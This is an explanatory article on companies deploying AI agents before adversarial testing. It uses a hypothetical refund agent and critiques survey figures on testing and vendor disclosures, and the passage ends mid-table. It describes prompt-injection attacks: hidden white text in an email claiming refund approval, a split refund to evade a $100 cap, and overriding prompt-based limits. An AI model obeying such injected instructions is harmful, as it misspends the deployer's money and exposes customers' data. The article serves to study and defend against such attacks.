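# How companies deploy AI agents before testing them, and what could reverse the order

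## What AI agents are and what testing them before launch means

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over several steps with the help of tools. A tool is any software that lets the model change something outside itself, for instance by sending an email, editing a database or moving money. Software companies began releasing agents in large numbers in 2024 and 2025, and businesses now use them to answer customers, write code and do office work. Many businesses put an agent to work on real accounts before anyone has tried to make it leak data or misspend money. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do and what people mean by testing it.

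### A refund agent, from idea to production

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online kitchen equipment shop gets about 300 refund requests a day by email. Four employees read them, look up each order, check it against the returns policy, and issue or refuse the refund. The manager would like software to do this.

The shop rents a platform from a company that sells tools for building customer-service agents, and that company pays OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to use a language model. The developer is the company that trains the model. The vendor sells the agent, or the platform for building it, and is sometimes also the developer. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own business. This arrangement is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and found that nearly all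 of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

On many of these platforms, the shop's staff don't have to write code. They fill in a template, connect the agent to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system, and set a trigger so that each new email starts the agent. The shop then runs a pilot. It copies last month's emails and orders into a separate system where no real money moves, runs the agent on them, and compares its decisions with those of the four employees. If the manager likes the result, the shop connects the agent to the real mailbox and payment account. Live use on real data, accounts or customers is called production. People use the word "pilot" loosely, and a company that lets an agent answer one real customer in ten may still call it a pilot, but this is small-scale production because the refunds are real.

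None of these companies sees the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that the vendor cannot foresee every setting where customers will use its platform, and the deployer cannot inspect the model's inner workings. They also argue that the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. A developer may have tested its model carefully and still not know what it will do with this shop's payment account.

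### What changes when software can act

If a chatbot gets the returns policy wrong, a customer may believe it and the shop may have to honour the mistake, but nothing happens until somebody acts. When the refund agent makes the same mistake, the money has already left the account. The line between chatbots and agents is blurry, and sellers have little reason to clarify it. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index only if, among other requirements, it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things in its surroundings as well as converse.

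How far an agent acts alone varies a lot. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a five-level scale based on the role left to the user. For the refund agent it would look like this:

| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles each email and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft reply |
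| 2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent share the queue, and the employee can take over any case |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent works through the queue and asks for guidance, such as whether a scratched pan counts as damaged |
| 4 | Approver | The agent pays on its own and stops only when it is stuck or the case needs sign-off, such as a refund above $100 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything; employees can read the log and switch it off |

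The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels to help companies sort their in-house agents by risk. It traces such scales back to one that predates language models, a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its makers require it to wait for a person, and a mediocre one can run at level 5 on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from the reach of an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with access to everything may ask before each step. The shop can therefore limit the damage by limiting the agent's reach, with a hard cap of $100 in the payment system, or its autonomy, with an approval step. Approval is the weaker protection because an employee who has approved two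 hundred correct refunds in a morning will probably not read the next one closely. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

The scale fits the refund agent imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. But the shop's staff have the role that matters for control, and they may not know that a given case exists.

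According to Staufer and colleagues, deployed business agents often run at levels 3 to 5, where a new email or a database change triggers the agent and no person is involved while the task runs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 case studies, suggests more caution: 68% of live agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes this to builders deliberately limiting agents because they could not yet rely on them for longer runs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure may be out of date. The figure is also less reassuring because an agent can finish a whole task within ten steps. The refund agent needs about five: read the email, find the order, check the policy, pay the refund and reply.

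Some companies go further and let agents alter live software systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported on a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 56% already allowed certain changes to production with automated checks but no human review, or were working towards that within a year. The July figure was 75%. Practice is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the 19-point drop may be due more to differences in who answered the survey.

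### Prompt injection

Unlike most ordinary software, an AI agent can't reliably separate its instructions from the material it reads, because its language model receives both as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a customer might write to the shop about a broken kettle and add, in white text on a white background, that they have already been approved for refunds on every order from the past year. An employee wouldn't see that line, and would be suspicious if they did, but the agent reads it with the rest of the message and may act on it.

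The attacker needs only the shop's published email address, not a password or access to its computers. The agent's whole job is to read mail from strangers, so the shop cannot block those emails without giving up the agent.

### Four activities that go by the name of testing

A company can do one kind of testing thoroughly and never touch the others.

Functional evaluation checks whether the agent does its intended task correctly under ordinary conditions. The shop's pilot, for example, would show that the agent miscounts the 30-day return window around a public holiday or fails to refund postage. It would almost certainly not show how the agent handles the white-text email, because last month's customers were nearly all honest. Teams commonly describe this sort of checking. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% relied on people to validate outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge,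 often in combination, and they checked whether each output was correct.

A security assessment is any review of a tool's security, a definition so broad that a buyer learns little from the term. In the simplest kind, the vendor fills in a questionnaire and sends a certificate such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a service company protects data. For the shop, a decent assessment of this kind might reveal serious problems, such as that the agent's login opens the entire payment account when it only needs the refund function, or that the vendor keeps customers' emails for years. But the reviewer may never have run the agent, and in that case doesn't know how it responds to a hostile email. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors of business platforms define safety mainly through this kind of compliance and data security, and seldom through tests of the agent itself.

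The most intensive form of testing is adversarial testing, also called red teaming, in which people try to make the agent do harm, leak data or exceed its permissions. Testers at the shop would send fifty variations of the white-text email, ask for a $400 refund in four parts to get around the $100 cap, and pose as a customer's husband to get her address. They can only try the attacks they think of, and they could still miss the holiday error because it is of no use to an attacker.

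Monitoring starts after launch. Staff or software watch the agent's log and raise an alarm when, for example, refunds double on a Sunday night. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody anticipated, including changes in behaviour after the developer updates the model, but only once they have happened. It may never detect a patient thief whose false claims look like everyone else's. The deployer may also lack the means to monitor the agent. For 12 of the 30 products they examined, Staufer and colleagues found either no monitoring of usage or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.

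Companies sometimes cite monitoring or human approval as a reason to skip adversarial tests. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) presents a tool for such tests and so has an interest in the matter, but it fairly objects that a person supervising an agent depends on the system to show the right warnings. Someone therefore has to find out beforehand which warnings those are.

Assurance is all the evidence that justifies relying on an agent for a stated use, including test results, access limits and monitoring. To make launch depend on assurance, a company sets a release gate, a rule that no agent enters production until it has passed a specified check and a named person has signed off.

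### How many companies have agents in production

Roughly four in ten large companies appear to have moved beyond pilots with AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, gives the clearest breakdown. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Another 33% were split about evenly between piloting and experimenting, and 27% used no agents. At smaller organisations, 22% were scaling agents, hardly more than the year before, 37% were piloting or experimenting, and 41% used none.

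"Scaling" is not quite the same as using agents in production, since a company with a single live agent might well have answered "piloting". Even in IT, the business function where agents were most common, only 12% of respondents reported scaling them.

Surveys with looser questions produce far higher numbers. The business-services company Genpact surveyed 2,005 decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 79% reported agents in production, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). However, Genpact's head of research has said that respondents could count chatbots and copilots, and only 20% reported broad and consistent use. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 92% of 292 executives surveyed in March said autonomous agents were in moderate or widespread use. The question gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent,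 and Okta sells security products for agents. KPMG put the share at 62% in the third quarter of 2026, but described it as "deployment" in one passage and "building, testing, or deploying" in another, so it is unclear how many of those companies had deployed agents. IBM asked 1,667 executives a more relevant question, whether agents act across workflows, and 48% said yes, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), which is fairly close to McKinsey's 40%.

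The share using agents must be much lower among businesses of all sizes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026, and agents account for only part of that use. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, and only a tenth of those used it extensively.

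Much of the difference between official and commercial figures for AI use comes from how they count firms. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two surveys. AI use was 18% in the one that counts every firm once and 78% in the one that weights firms by number of employees, because large employers have adopted AI and most small firms have not. A kitchen shop with a refund agent is still unusual, but its customers probably deal with other companies that have one.

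### Why the order matters

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 2% of claims, at $60 each. In a pilot, the shop finds the error and spends a week fixing it. In production, with 300 claims a day, the same error costs $360 a day, or about $10,800 if nobody notices until the accounts close at the end of the month. This estimate assumes the mistakes fall at random. The loss could be larger if someone discovers a trick that works, because they will repeat it and may tell others. The shop can try to recover money, but it cannot take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to the wrong person.

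Withdrawing a live agent is also harder than delaying one. By the time someone discovers the fault, the shop may have moved three of its four employees to other work, and customers may be used to getting refunds within a minute. On some business platforms, Staufer and colleagues report, the only way to stop one agent is to stop all of them or retract the deployment. A manager will therefore be tempted to leave the faulty agent running while someone looks for a fix.

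Deloitte argues that adding oversight after deployment is likely to be slower and more expensive than building it in from the start. It gives no figures for this, and it advises companies on such matters, but the argument is plausible. Its survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders suggests that many companies will be adding oversight late. While 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, only 21% said their companies had a mature system for governing them.

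Some faults appear only in live use, when real customers make odd requests, so testing before launch can't catch them all. The usual answer is a staged rollout, in which people review the results of each step before giving the agent more access or independence. The shop might begin with refunds up to $20 and have an employee approve each one, then drop the approval, then raise the limit. Each step needs its own check, because a test result applies only to the agent as it was when tested. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's level of autonomy, and the developer would have to apply again if a new tool or setting changed how the agent behaves. If the shop later lets its refund agent edit customer accounts, it will need new tests, because the ones it ran before launch covered only refunds.

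## How often agents go live untested

No published survey seems to have measured what share of AI agents reach production without an adversarial test. The available surveys cover related questions, such as whether a company reviews the security of its AI tools or whether its IT department approved an agent. Vendors and journalists often quote the results as if they measured that share. The figures range from 14% to 64%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions of different groups.

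### Four questions to ask of a survey figure

If a headline said that 80% of companies test their AI agents, readers would need to know the exact question pollsters asked, whom they asked, what the 80% is a share of, and who paid for the poll before relying on the figure.

Respondents may have ticked a box beside "We evaluate our AI for quality, security or compliance". A shop could truthfully tick that box without ever trying to make its refund agent misbehave, if it had only compared the agent's decisions with those of its employees or only filed the vendor's SOC 2 certificate.

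Survey results can differ severalfold depending on who responds. Docker's *What's Holding Back AI Agents?* found that 60% of organisations had agents in production, while NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) found that 14% did. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision makers. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, surveyed 164 heads of security and data. Developers may know of agents that the security department doesn't know about, and people who build agents are probably keener to answer questions about them.

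The share of companies that test agents can be much higher than the share of agents tested. If 100 companies have 50 agents each, and 80 of the companies have tested one agent, then 80% of companies have done some testing, but only 80 of the 5,000 agents, or 1.6%, have been tested. A regulator worried about harm to the public needs the share of agents tested, which surveys seldom provide, perhaps because few executives could say how many agents their company has.

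Survey sponsors can usually shape the results without inventing numbers, because they choose the questions and write the headline. A company that sells security tests gains if testing looks rare. Most vendors' surveys describe reckless launches, but in Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. This more cautious picture also suits Okta, which sells software meant to remove those concerns.

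### Surveys about having a process

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents answered yes when asked whether their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% reported periodic reviews, 24% reported a single assessment, and roughly a third reported no process at all.

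A yes to this question reveals little about agents. "AI tools" includes chatbots and programs that transcribe meetings, and "assess" includes sending the vendor a questionnaire. An organisation can also have a process but apply it to only some of its tools.

The World Economic Forum received 873 responses from 99 countries in August and September 2025 and kept 804 after checking respondents' qualifications. The respondents included senior executives, academics, people from civil society and public-sector security leaders, so they are not a cross-section of businesses. Some of the rise from 37% to 64% may therefore reflect a change in who answered. According to Board Agenda's *The Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the consultancy Accenture collaborated on the report. Accenture sells security services and would have little reason to exaggerate how well prepared its potential clients are,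 so a large part of the rise is probably real.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, had a much better sample and found a much lower number. Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Among those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

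The 24% with practices for managing AI risks is a share of the 31% of British businesses that answered the question, so the figure for all businesses is about 7%. The 24% is not the share among businesses using AI either, because the group that answered includes the 6% of businesses that were only considering AI and the 4% that were still adopting it. A firm without any AI has little reason to write rules for it. If every business with such practices was already using AI, the share among users would be about 35%. The true figure for users is somewhere below that, but the published results don't allow a more exact estimate.

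The gap between 64% and 24% exists mostly because the two surveys sampled different kinds of businesses. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and DSIT and the Home Office weighted their results to reflect that. Large businesses generally do more security work. For example, 72% of them had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, compared with 30% of businesses overall. The British question is also broader than the World Economic Forum's. A rule against pasting customer data into ChatGPT would count as a practice, even though it doesn't involve checking a tool before launch.

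For a business that rents its agent, a more telling result may be that only 15% of businesses had reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. A review that finds a problem doesn't necessarily stop a business from going ahead, and a business that does so could still answer yes to the World Economic Forum's question. In an interview for the same research, an employee of a medium-sized wholesale or retail business said they had pointed out, during implementation, that its new customer-management software did not support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection that requires a second proof of identity at login. The business adopted the software anyway.

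### Gravitee's 14.4%

The figure that only 14.4% of agents have full security approval comes from research by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents. Writers who repeat the figure disagree about what it measures.

According to Shadow AI Watch, 14.4% of agents "went live with full security and IT approval". DIGIT applies the figure to development teams instead, saying barely 14% had full approval for their new agents. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, first describes 14.4% as the share of agents that were approved, then warns further down the page that it is really the share of organisations that have approved all their agents. His title uses the first, more frightening reading, and he is promoting a product that controls which tools agents may connect to.

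Whether 14.4% is a share of organisations or of agents makes a large difference. Shadow AI Watch puts the average organisation in Gravitee's research at 37 agents, so 100 such organisations would have 3,700. If 14 of them had approved all their agents and the other 86 had each left one unapproved, only 14% of organisations would have full approval, but about 98% of agents would be approved. If 14.4% is instead a share of agents, more than 3,000 of the 3,700 are running without full approval.

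It is unclear which respondents the 14.4% figure comes from. IT Brief UK describes a survey by the polling company Opinion Matters of 750 senior technology staff, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, at organisations with more than 250 employees. Shadow AI Watch describes a second survey, of 919 people in leadership and technical roles, and appears to take the figure from that one. DIGIT mentions only the survey of 750, and Gravitee's own announcement of the research omits the figure.

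Another figure from the same research may have been inverted. Gravitee announced that 47% of agents were not actively monitored or secured, while Dumbris reports that 52.9% were unmonitored or only partly monitored. The two add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them may be the share of agents that companies do monitor. This could also be a coincidence, since there were two surveys. Gravitee multiplied its 47% by an estimate of three million agents in large American and British firms and described the result, about 1.5 million, as agents at risk of "going rogue", though nobody in the survey had reported that.

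None of these accounts gives the wording of the question behind the 14.4%, which anyone using the figure should get first. Without it, the figure shows at most that many organisations have agents that some responsible department never approved. Approval is also not the same as testing, since a security department can approve an agent on the basis of a questionnaire, and a team can attack its own agent thoroughly without telling IT that it exists.

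### Surveys that mention red teaming

Of these surveys, only NeuralTrust's asked about adversarial testing of agents. It asked, "Which agent security capabilities does your organization currently have in place?" and 19% of respondents chose red teaming from a list of options. Monitoring was the most common answer at 42%, followed by restricting access by role at 38%, and 27% chose filters against prompt injection.

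NeuralTrust's wording on red teaming is much more relevant than "a process to assess AI tools", but its 19% is a share of all 164 respondents. That includes the 46% whose organisations hadn't started with agents and the 40% that were still running pilots or proofs of concept. Only 14%, about 23 organisations, had agents in production or were scaling them, while about 31 had red teaming. The published percentages don't show how much these two groups overlap, so the share of companies with live agents that do red teaming could be anything from zero to 100%.

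The question also doesn't specify when the testing happens. A company with red teaming "in place" might attack every agent before launch, or it might hire testers once a year to check agents that are already running.

NeuralTrust sells adversarial testing, and its summary overstates adoption and monitoring compared with its survey data. The summary says 72% of organisations have implemented or are scaling agents, but the figure from the survey's adoption question is 14%, or 54% with every pilot included. The summary also says 65% monitor agents, compared with 42% in the detailed results. The 19% figure is the same in both.

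The report's chart of incident types shows prompt injection at 68% and gives the base as 164 respondents, which would mean about 112 organisations. But only 32 respondents (19.5%) reported any incident, so the 68% must be a share of some smaller group. If that group is the 32, the figure represents about 22 organisations. A Gravitee survey a few months later found that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent. Including suspicions and privacy problems would raise the figure, as would asking companies with more agents. Dumbris describes the 88% as having had "reportable" incidents, which suggests a legal duty to notify somebody.

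In a survey by the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, the share of practitioners using AI for red teaming rose from 33% in 2025 to 61%. SANS counted security professionals who use AI as a tool to attack any sort of system, such as a company's website or email, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies red-team their AI. A tester who has ChatGPT write a fake invoice to see whether the accounts department will pay it would count, even if the company has no agents. SANS introduced the figure with the words "Red teaming moved from minority to majority practice in a single year", which a hurried reader could take to mean that most companies now red-team their AI.

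The 61% in the SANS survey is also a share of 536 individual IT and security practitioners, not of companies. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking whether AI is being tested or is doing the testing. The World Economic Forum's report includes both kinds of figure within a few paragraphs. It found that 64% of organisations have a process for the security of AI, and that 77% use AI to defend themselves.

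### Small samples and willing respondents

Academic researchers have surveyed people closer to the building of agents, but in much smaller samples. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seven of them (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 19 (70.4%) left testing to developers as a side task. Seventeen (63%) had little confidence that they could tell whether a new version of the underlying model had improved their product.

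These answers concern functional evaluation, so they aren't direct evidence about adversarial testing, but they make it less likely that such testing is widespread. A company that hasn't decided what a correct output looks like will have trouble deciding what counts as a successful attack, except in blatant cases such as stolen money.

Lu and colleagues were presenting a new set of tests, so they had some interest in showing that companies need one, but their results support that case. They turned work from seven companies into 94 tasks and gave them to commercial agent products. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, scored 64 out of 100. The same model scored 53 in OpenAI's Codex. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study and would probably score higher. But the 11-point difference came from the software around the model, so a company that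 relies only on the model developer's tests of the model itself would miss it.

How much can a survey of 27 companies establish? Pollsters usually give a margin of error, the range within which a result would fall 95 times out of 100 if they repeated the survey with new random samples. For a share *p* and *n* respondents, it is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The World Economic Forum's figure of 64% among 804 respondents has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 804), or about 3 percentage points. The same calculation for 63% of 27 companies gives 18 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 81%, so the survey is too small to show whether most such companies lack confidence in their updates. Each company accounts for almost 4 points, and if two fewer had reported a lack of confidence, the figure would have been 56%.

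The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that every company was equally likely to end up in the survey, which is doubtful for all the figures here except those from the British government's sample. People choose whether to answer, and those with something to be proud of may be more willing to. Suppose that 47% of organisations have a process for assessing AI tools, and that they are twice as likely as the others to respond. The survey will then receive 94 responses from organisations with a process for every 53 from those without, and will report that 64% have one.

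That error is 17 points, more than five times the sampling error, and a larger survey wouldn't reduce it. The two-to-one ratio is invented, and the bias could also run the other way, because a security chief struggling to fund testing may be glad to tell NeuralTrust that the company does none.

### Limiting agents instead of testing them

A company might reasonably skip adversarial tests if its agent can do very little harm. The best evidence that companies think this way is *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study by researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and 6 with one in a pilot, and ran an online survey between July and October 2025. They kept the 86 of 306 responses that described a system in production or a pilot.

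Some results rest on even fewer than 86 answers, because every question was optional and the form skipped questions according to earlier answers. The finding that 68% of agents stop for a person within about ten steps, and 47% within five, comes from only 60 answers. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation, and 23 of them (74%, with a margin of error of about 15 points) relied on human checks. Respondents could choose several methods, and 42% used fixed rules.

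Of the 20 teams that the researchers interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with known correct answers. These 15 teams still tested their agents through user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of the agent. Most of these methods, however, need people who are already using the agent. A benchmark set is also a tool for functional evaluation, so whether a team has one doesn't show whether it has tested its agent against attacks such as prompt injection.

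The teams had practical reasons for going without tests. In regulated fields there was no public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that makes voice agents customised each one so heavily that no common test would fit. An error by an AI agent in insurance might come to light only long after the decision, through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

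Instead, the teams limited what their agents could do. One agent that investigates faults in live software could only write reports for engineers. Agents that could make changes made them first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where automatic rules checked the result. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and the only team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox. Many teams also gave their agents to their own staff first, who could catch errors before customers saw them. In the survey, 52% of agents served mainly employees and 40% mainly outside customers.

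A Gartner (2025) survey of 360 IT leaders found a similar pattern. In May and June 2025, 75% said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent or had already deployed one, but only 15% were even considering agents that run without human oversight. Many companies had tested their agents for correctness and were launching them under supervision, with few ways to cause damage, so it is too crude to say that companies are launching untested agents.

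How well a limit replaces testing depends on where it is enforced. If the payment system refuses any refund above $100, a malicious email can't change that. But the interviewed teams also limited their agents through prompting, or written instructions to the model. An attacker who can get text to the agent is adding to the same input that contains those instructions, and may be able to override them. Even a sound limit can have gaps that somebody has to look for, such as a $400 refund claimed in four parts.

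An agent with read-only access to a customer database can still leak the data if it also writes to people outside the company. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Teams told the interviewers that they put quality and correctness ahead of security and regarded security as a by-product of restrictions such as read-only access. That approach is probably fine for an internal agent that drafts bug reports, where a full adversarial test might waste money, but it isn't fine for an agent that answers strangers and looks up their orders.

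The evidence also comes from an unusual group and is older than it looks. The researchers recruited through their own networks, a Berkeley summit and an online course, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies that sell models or agents, including Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the work with gifts. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Companies may have loosened the limits since the study finished in November 2025, and the VentureBeat survey of August 2026 suggests that many are at least heading that way. If they do so without adding tests, they lose the best argument for having skipped them.

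### Why 64% and 19% can't be averaged

The World Economic Forum's 64% and NeuralTrust's 19% can't be averaged to estimate that about 40% of companies test their agents, because the two surveys measured different things. The World Economic Forum counted organisations with some way of assessing some AI tools. NeuralTrust counted organisations with red teaming for agents, in a sample that included many organisations with no agents.

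Different surveys would classify the kitchen equipment shop differently. Suppose its IT manager has reviewed the vendor's security questionnaire and approved the refund agent, and its employees have checked the agent's decisions on last month's emails, but nobody has sent the agent a hostile message.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Out of | Margin of error, if the sample were random | Would the shop count? |
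|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 64% have a process to assess AI tools before deployment | 804 respondents, not all from businesses | 3 points | Yes |
| DSIT and Home Office | 24% have practices to manage AI's cyber risks | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI | About 4 points | Yes |
| Gravitee | 14.4% have full security and IT approval | Agents, organisations or teams, depending on the account | 2 to 3 points | Yes |
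| *Measuring Agents in Production* | 74% have people check outputs | 31 practitioners with deployed agents | 15 points | Yes |
| NeuralTrust | 19% have red teaming in place | 164 security and data leaders, nearly half without agents | 6 points | No |

The shop would count as careful in four of the five surveys, and the white-text email might still empty its account.

The two figures give a loose range for the share of organisations that do adversarial testing before launch. An organisation that attacks its AI tools before deployment presumably has a process for assessing them, so the share among the World Economic Forum's respondents can hardly be above 64%. It is probably a good deal lower, since questionnaires take less work than attacks. The 19% is a weaker guide to the bottom of the range. Companies with live agents may do more red teaming than companies still considering them, which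 would put the true figure higher. But some of the 19% may test only after launch, or test one agent in ten, which would put it lower.

It is likely that most large organisations now check something before an AI tool goes live, but that only a minority test their agents by attacking them first. Two findings support this without relying on either percentage. The interviewed teams put correctness ahead of security, and most of the AI product companies in Lu and colleagues' survey treated testing as a side task. The evidence is too thin for a more precise estimate. It also covers very different kinds of agents, and leaving one untested matters much less if it summarises meetings than if it pays refunds.

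Pollsters could find out how often agents go live untested by asking a random sample of companies with at least one live agent, "Of the agents your organisation put into production in the past year, how many did someone deliberately try to misuse before launch, with the same tools and permissions they have now?" They would ask separately about agents that can spend money, change records or send messages to outsiders. Many companies would have to answer that they don't know, and it would be useful to learn how many. In the meantime, a buyer or an underwriter can ask a single company the same question and request its test records.

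## What vendors publish about their own testing

A buyer who wants an agent's test records will probably look first at what the vendor has published, which for most agents is very little. The most careful count is the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, in which Staufer and colleagues could find no internal safety results for 25 of 30 widely used agents.

### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidate products to 30 general-purpose agents that customers can use without software engineering. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and five are agents that operate a web browser. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Salesforce Agentforce, the kind of product the kitchen equipment shop would rent.

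Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They used only public information and didn't test any agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. The Index is current as of 31 December 2025.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with about 8% of the entries in the other 37 fields. The share of empty safety fields was highest for enterprise platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

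The 66% somewhat overstates how much vendors are holding back. One of the eight fields records known security incidents, and only eight agents had any, so a blank there may just mean nothing went wrong. Another field covers benchmark scores, which mostly measure what an agent can do. The results for individual fields are easier to interpret. No internal safety results were available for 25 agents, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only five had no compliance documents.

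A system card is a document in which a company describes how it evaluated an AI system and what it found. Most system cards cover a model. Staufer and colleagues list only four agents with their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. That count may be too high, because the entry for Claude Code relies on a section on agent misuse in the card for the model Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with a dedicated card. They warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance.

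### Why "none found" doesn't mean "none done"

In the Index, "None" means the researchers confirmed something was absent, and "None found" means only that they found no public information about it. A vendor marked "None found" may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Perplexity, for example, has published research on preventing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of its browser agent, Comet. Salesforce's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes "several end-to-end adversarial tests" of its products for problems such as bias and toxicity, but a buyer would still need to ask which attacks the testers tried on Agentforce and how many worked.

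A full report of successful attacks would help future attackers, so a vendor may reasonably show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement or whose contracts require it. But a vendor could publish the number of attacks and the share that succeeded without explaining how to repeat them, and a vendor with good results would benefit from publishing these figures. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that vendors didn't test. Some of the 25 agents have probably been tested seriously and others not at all, but a buyer can't tell which from public information.

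### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service, and its Breeze agents work inside the customer database. A business builds an agent by filling in a template and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

Staufer and colleagues report that a company called PacketLabs gave Breeze a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. They found no account of the method or results, so a buyer can't know whether PacketLabs sent the agents hostile messages or only looked for ordinary flaws in the software around them.

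Adversa AI, a security company, says in its profile *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* that PacketLabs found a low overall risk but also found that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. The profile cites the Index for this in one place and HubSpot's documents about its models in another. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Index paper, which says there are no published results. A buyer should ask HubSpot for the PacketLabs report, because when an agent reads messages from strangers, a prompt injection problem that isn't fully fixed matters more than a low overall risk rating.

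HubSpot's own pages don't establish whether it tested its AI agents before deploying them. The company promises customers "AI you can understand and verify". Its trust page, HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, showed the same three security frameworks beside each of 14 agents, whether the agent suggested blog topics or contacted potential customers. Another page, HubSpot's *Content Generation*, named two specific privacy controls for the customer service agent: the model provider doesn't retain data, and third parties don't train models on it. HubSpot matched these controls to the third item on a list of ten risks for language models from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The first item is prompt injection. The entry for another agent still had the placeholder text "Description of the new feature".

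The most detailed test results a buyer is likely to find come from G2, a software review site. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 customer service tasks across four runs. Tasks that failed to run scored zero, so some of the failures may not have been wrong answers. A language model rated the agent's responses at 83% for accuracy and 69% for following policy. This functional evaluation would help a shop estimate how many refunds the agent will get wrong, but it doesn't show whether a thief could talk the agent into paying more.

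Even a complete report from PacketLabs would cover only part of what the shop puts into production. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product that neither the platform nor the business using it can fully inspect. The customer may not know which model the agent uses, because HubSpot selects it automatically. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze supported only OpenAI's models, while Adversa AI's profile also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. HubSpot may have added Claude between the two reviews. If it did, a test run before the change would not have covered the current agent.

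### What security certificates attest

Vendors that publish no test results often publish certificates. The three that buyers are most likely to see cover the following, according to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*:

| Document | What the auditor examines | What the shop might learn from it |
|---|---|---|
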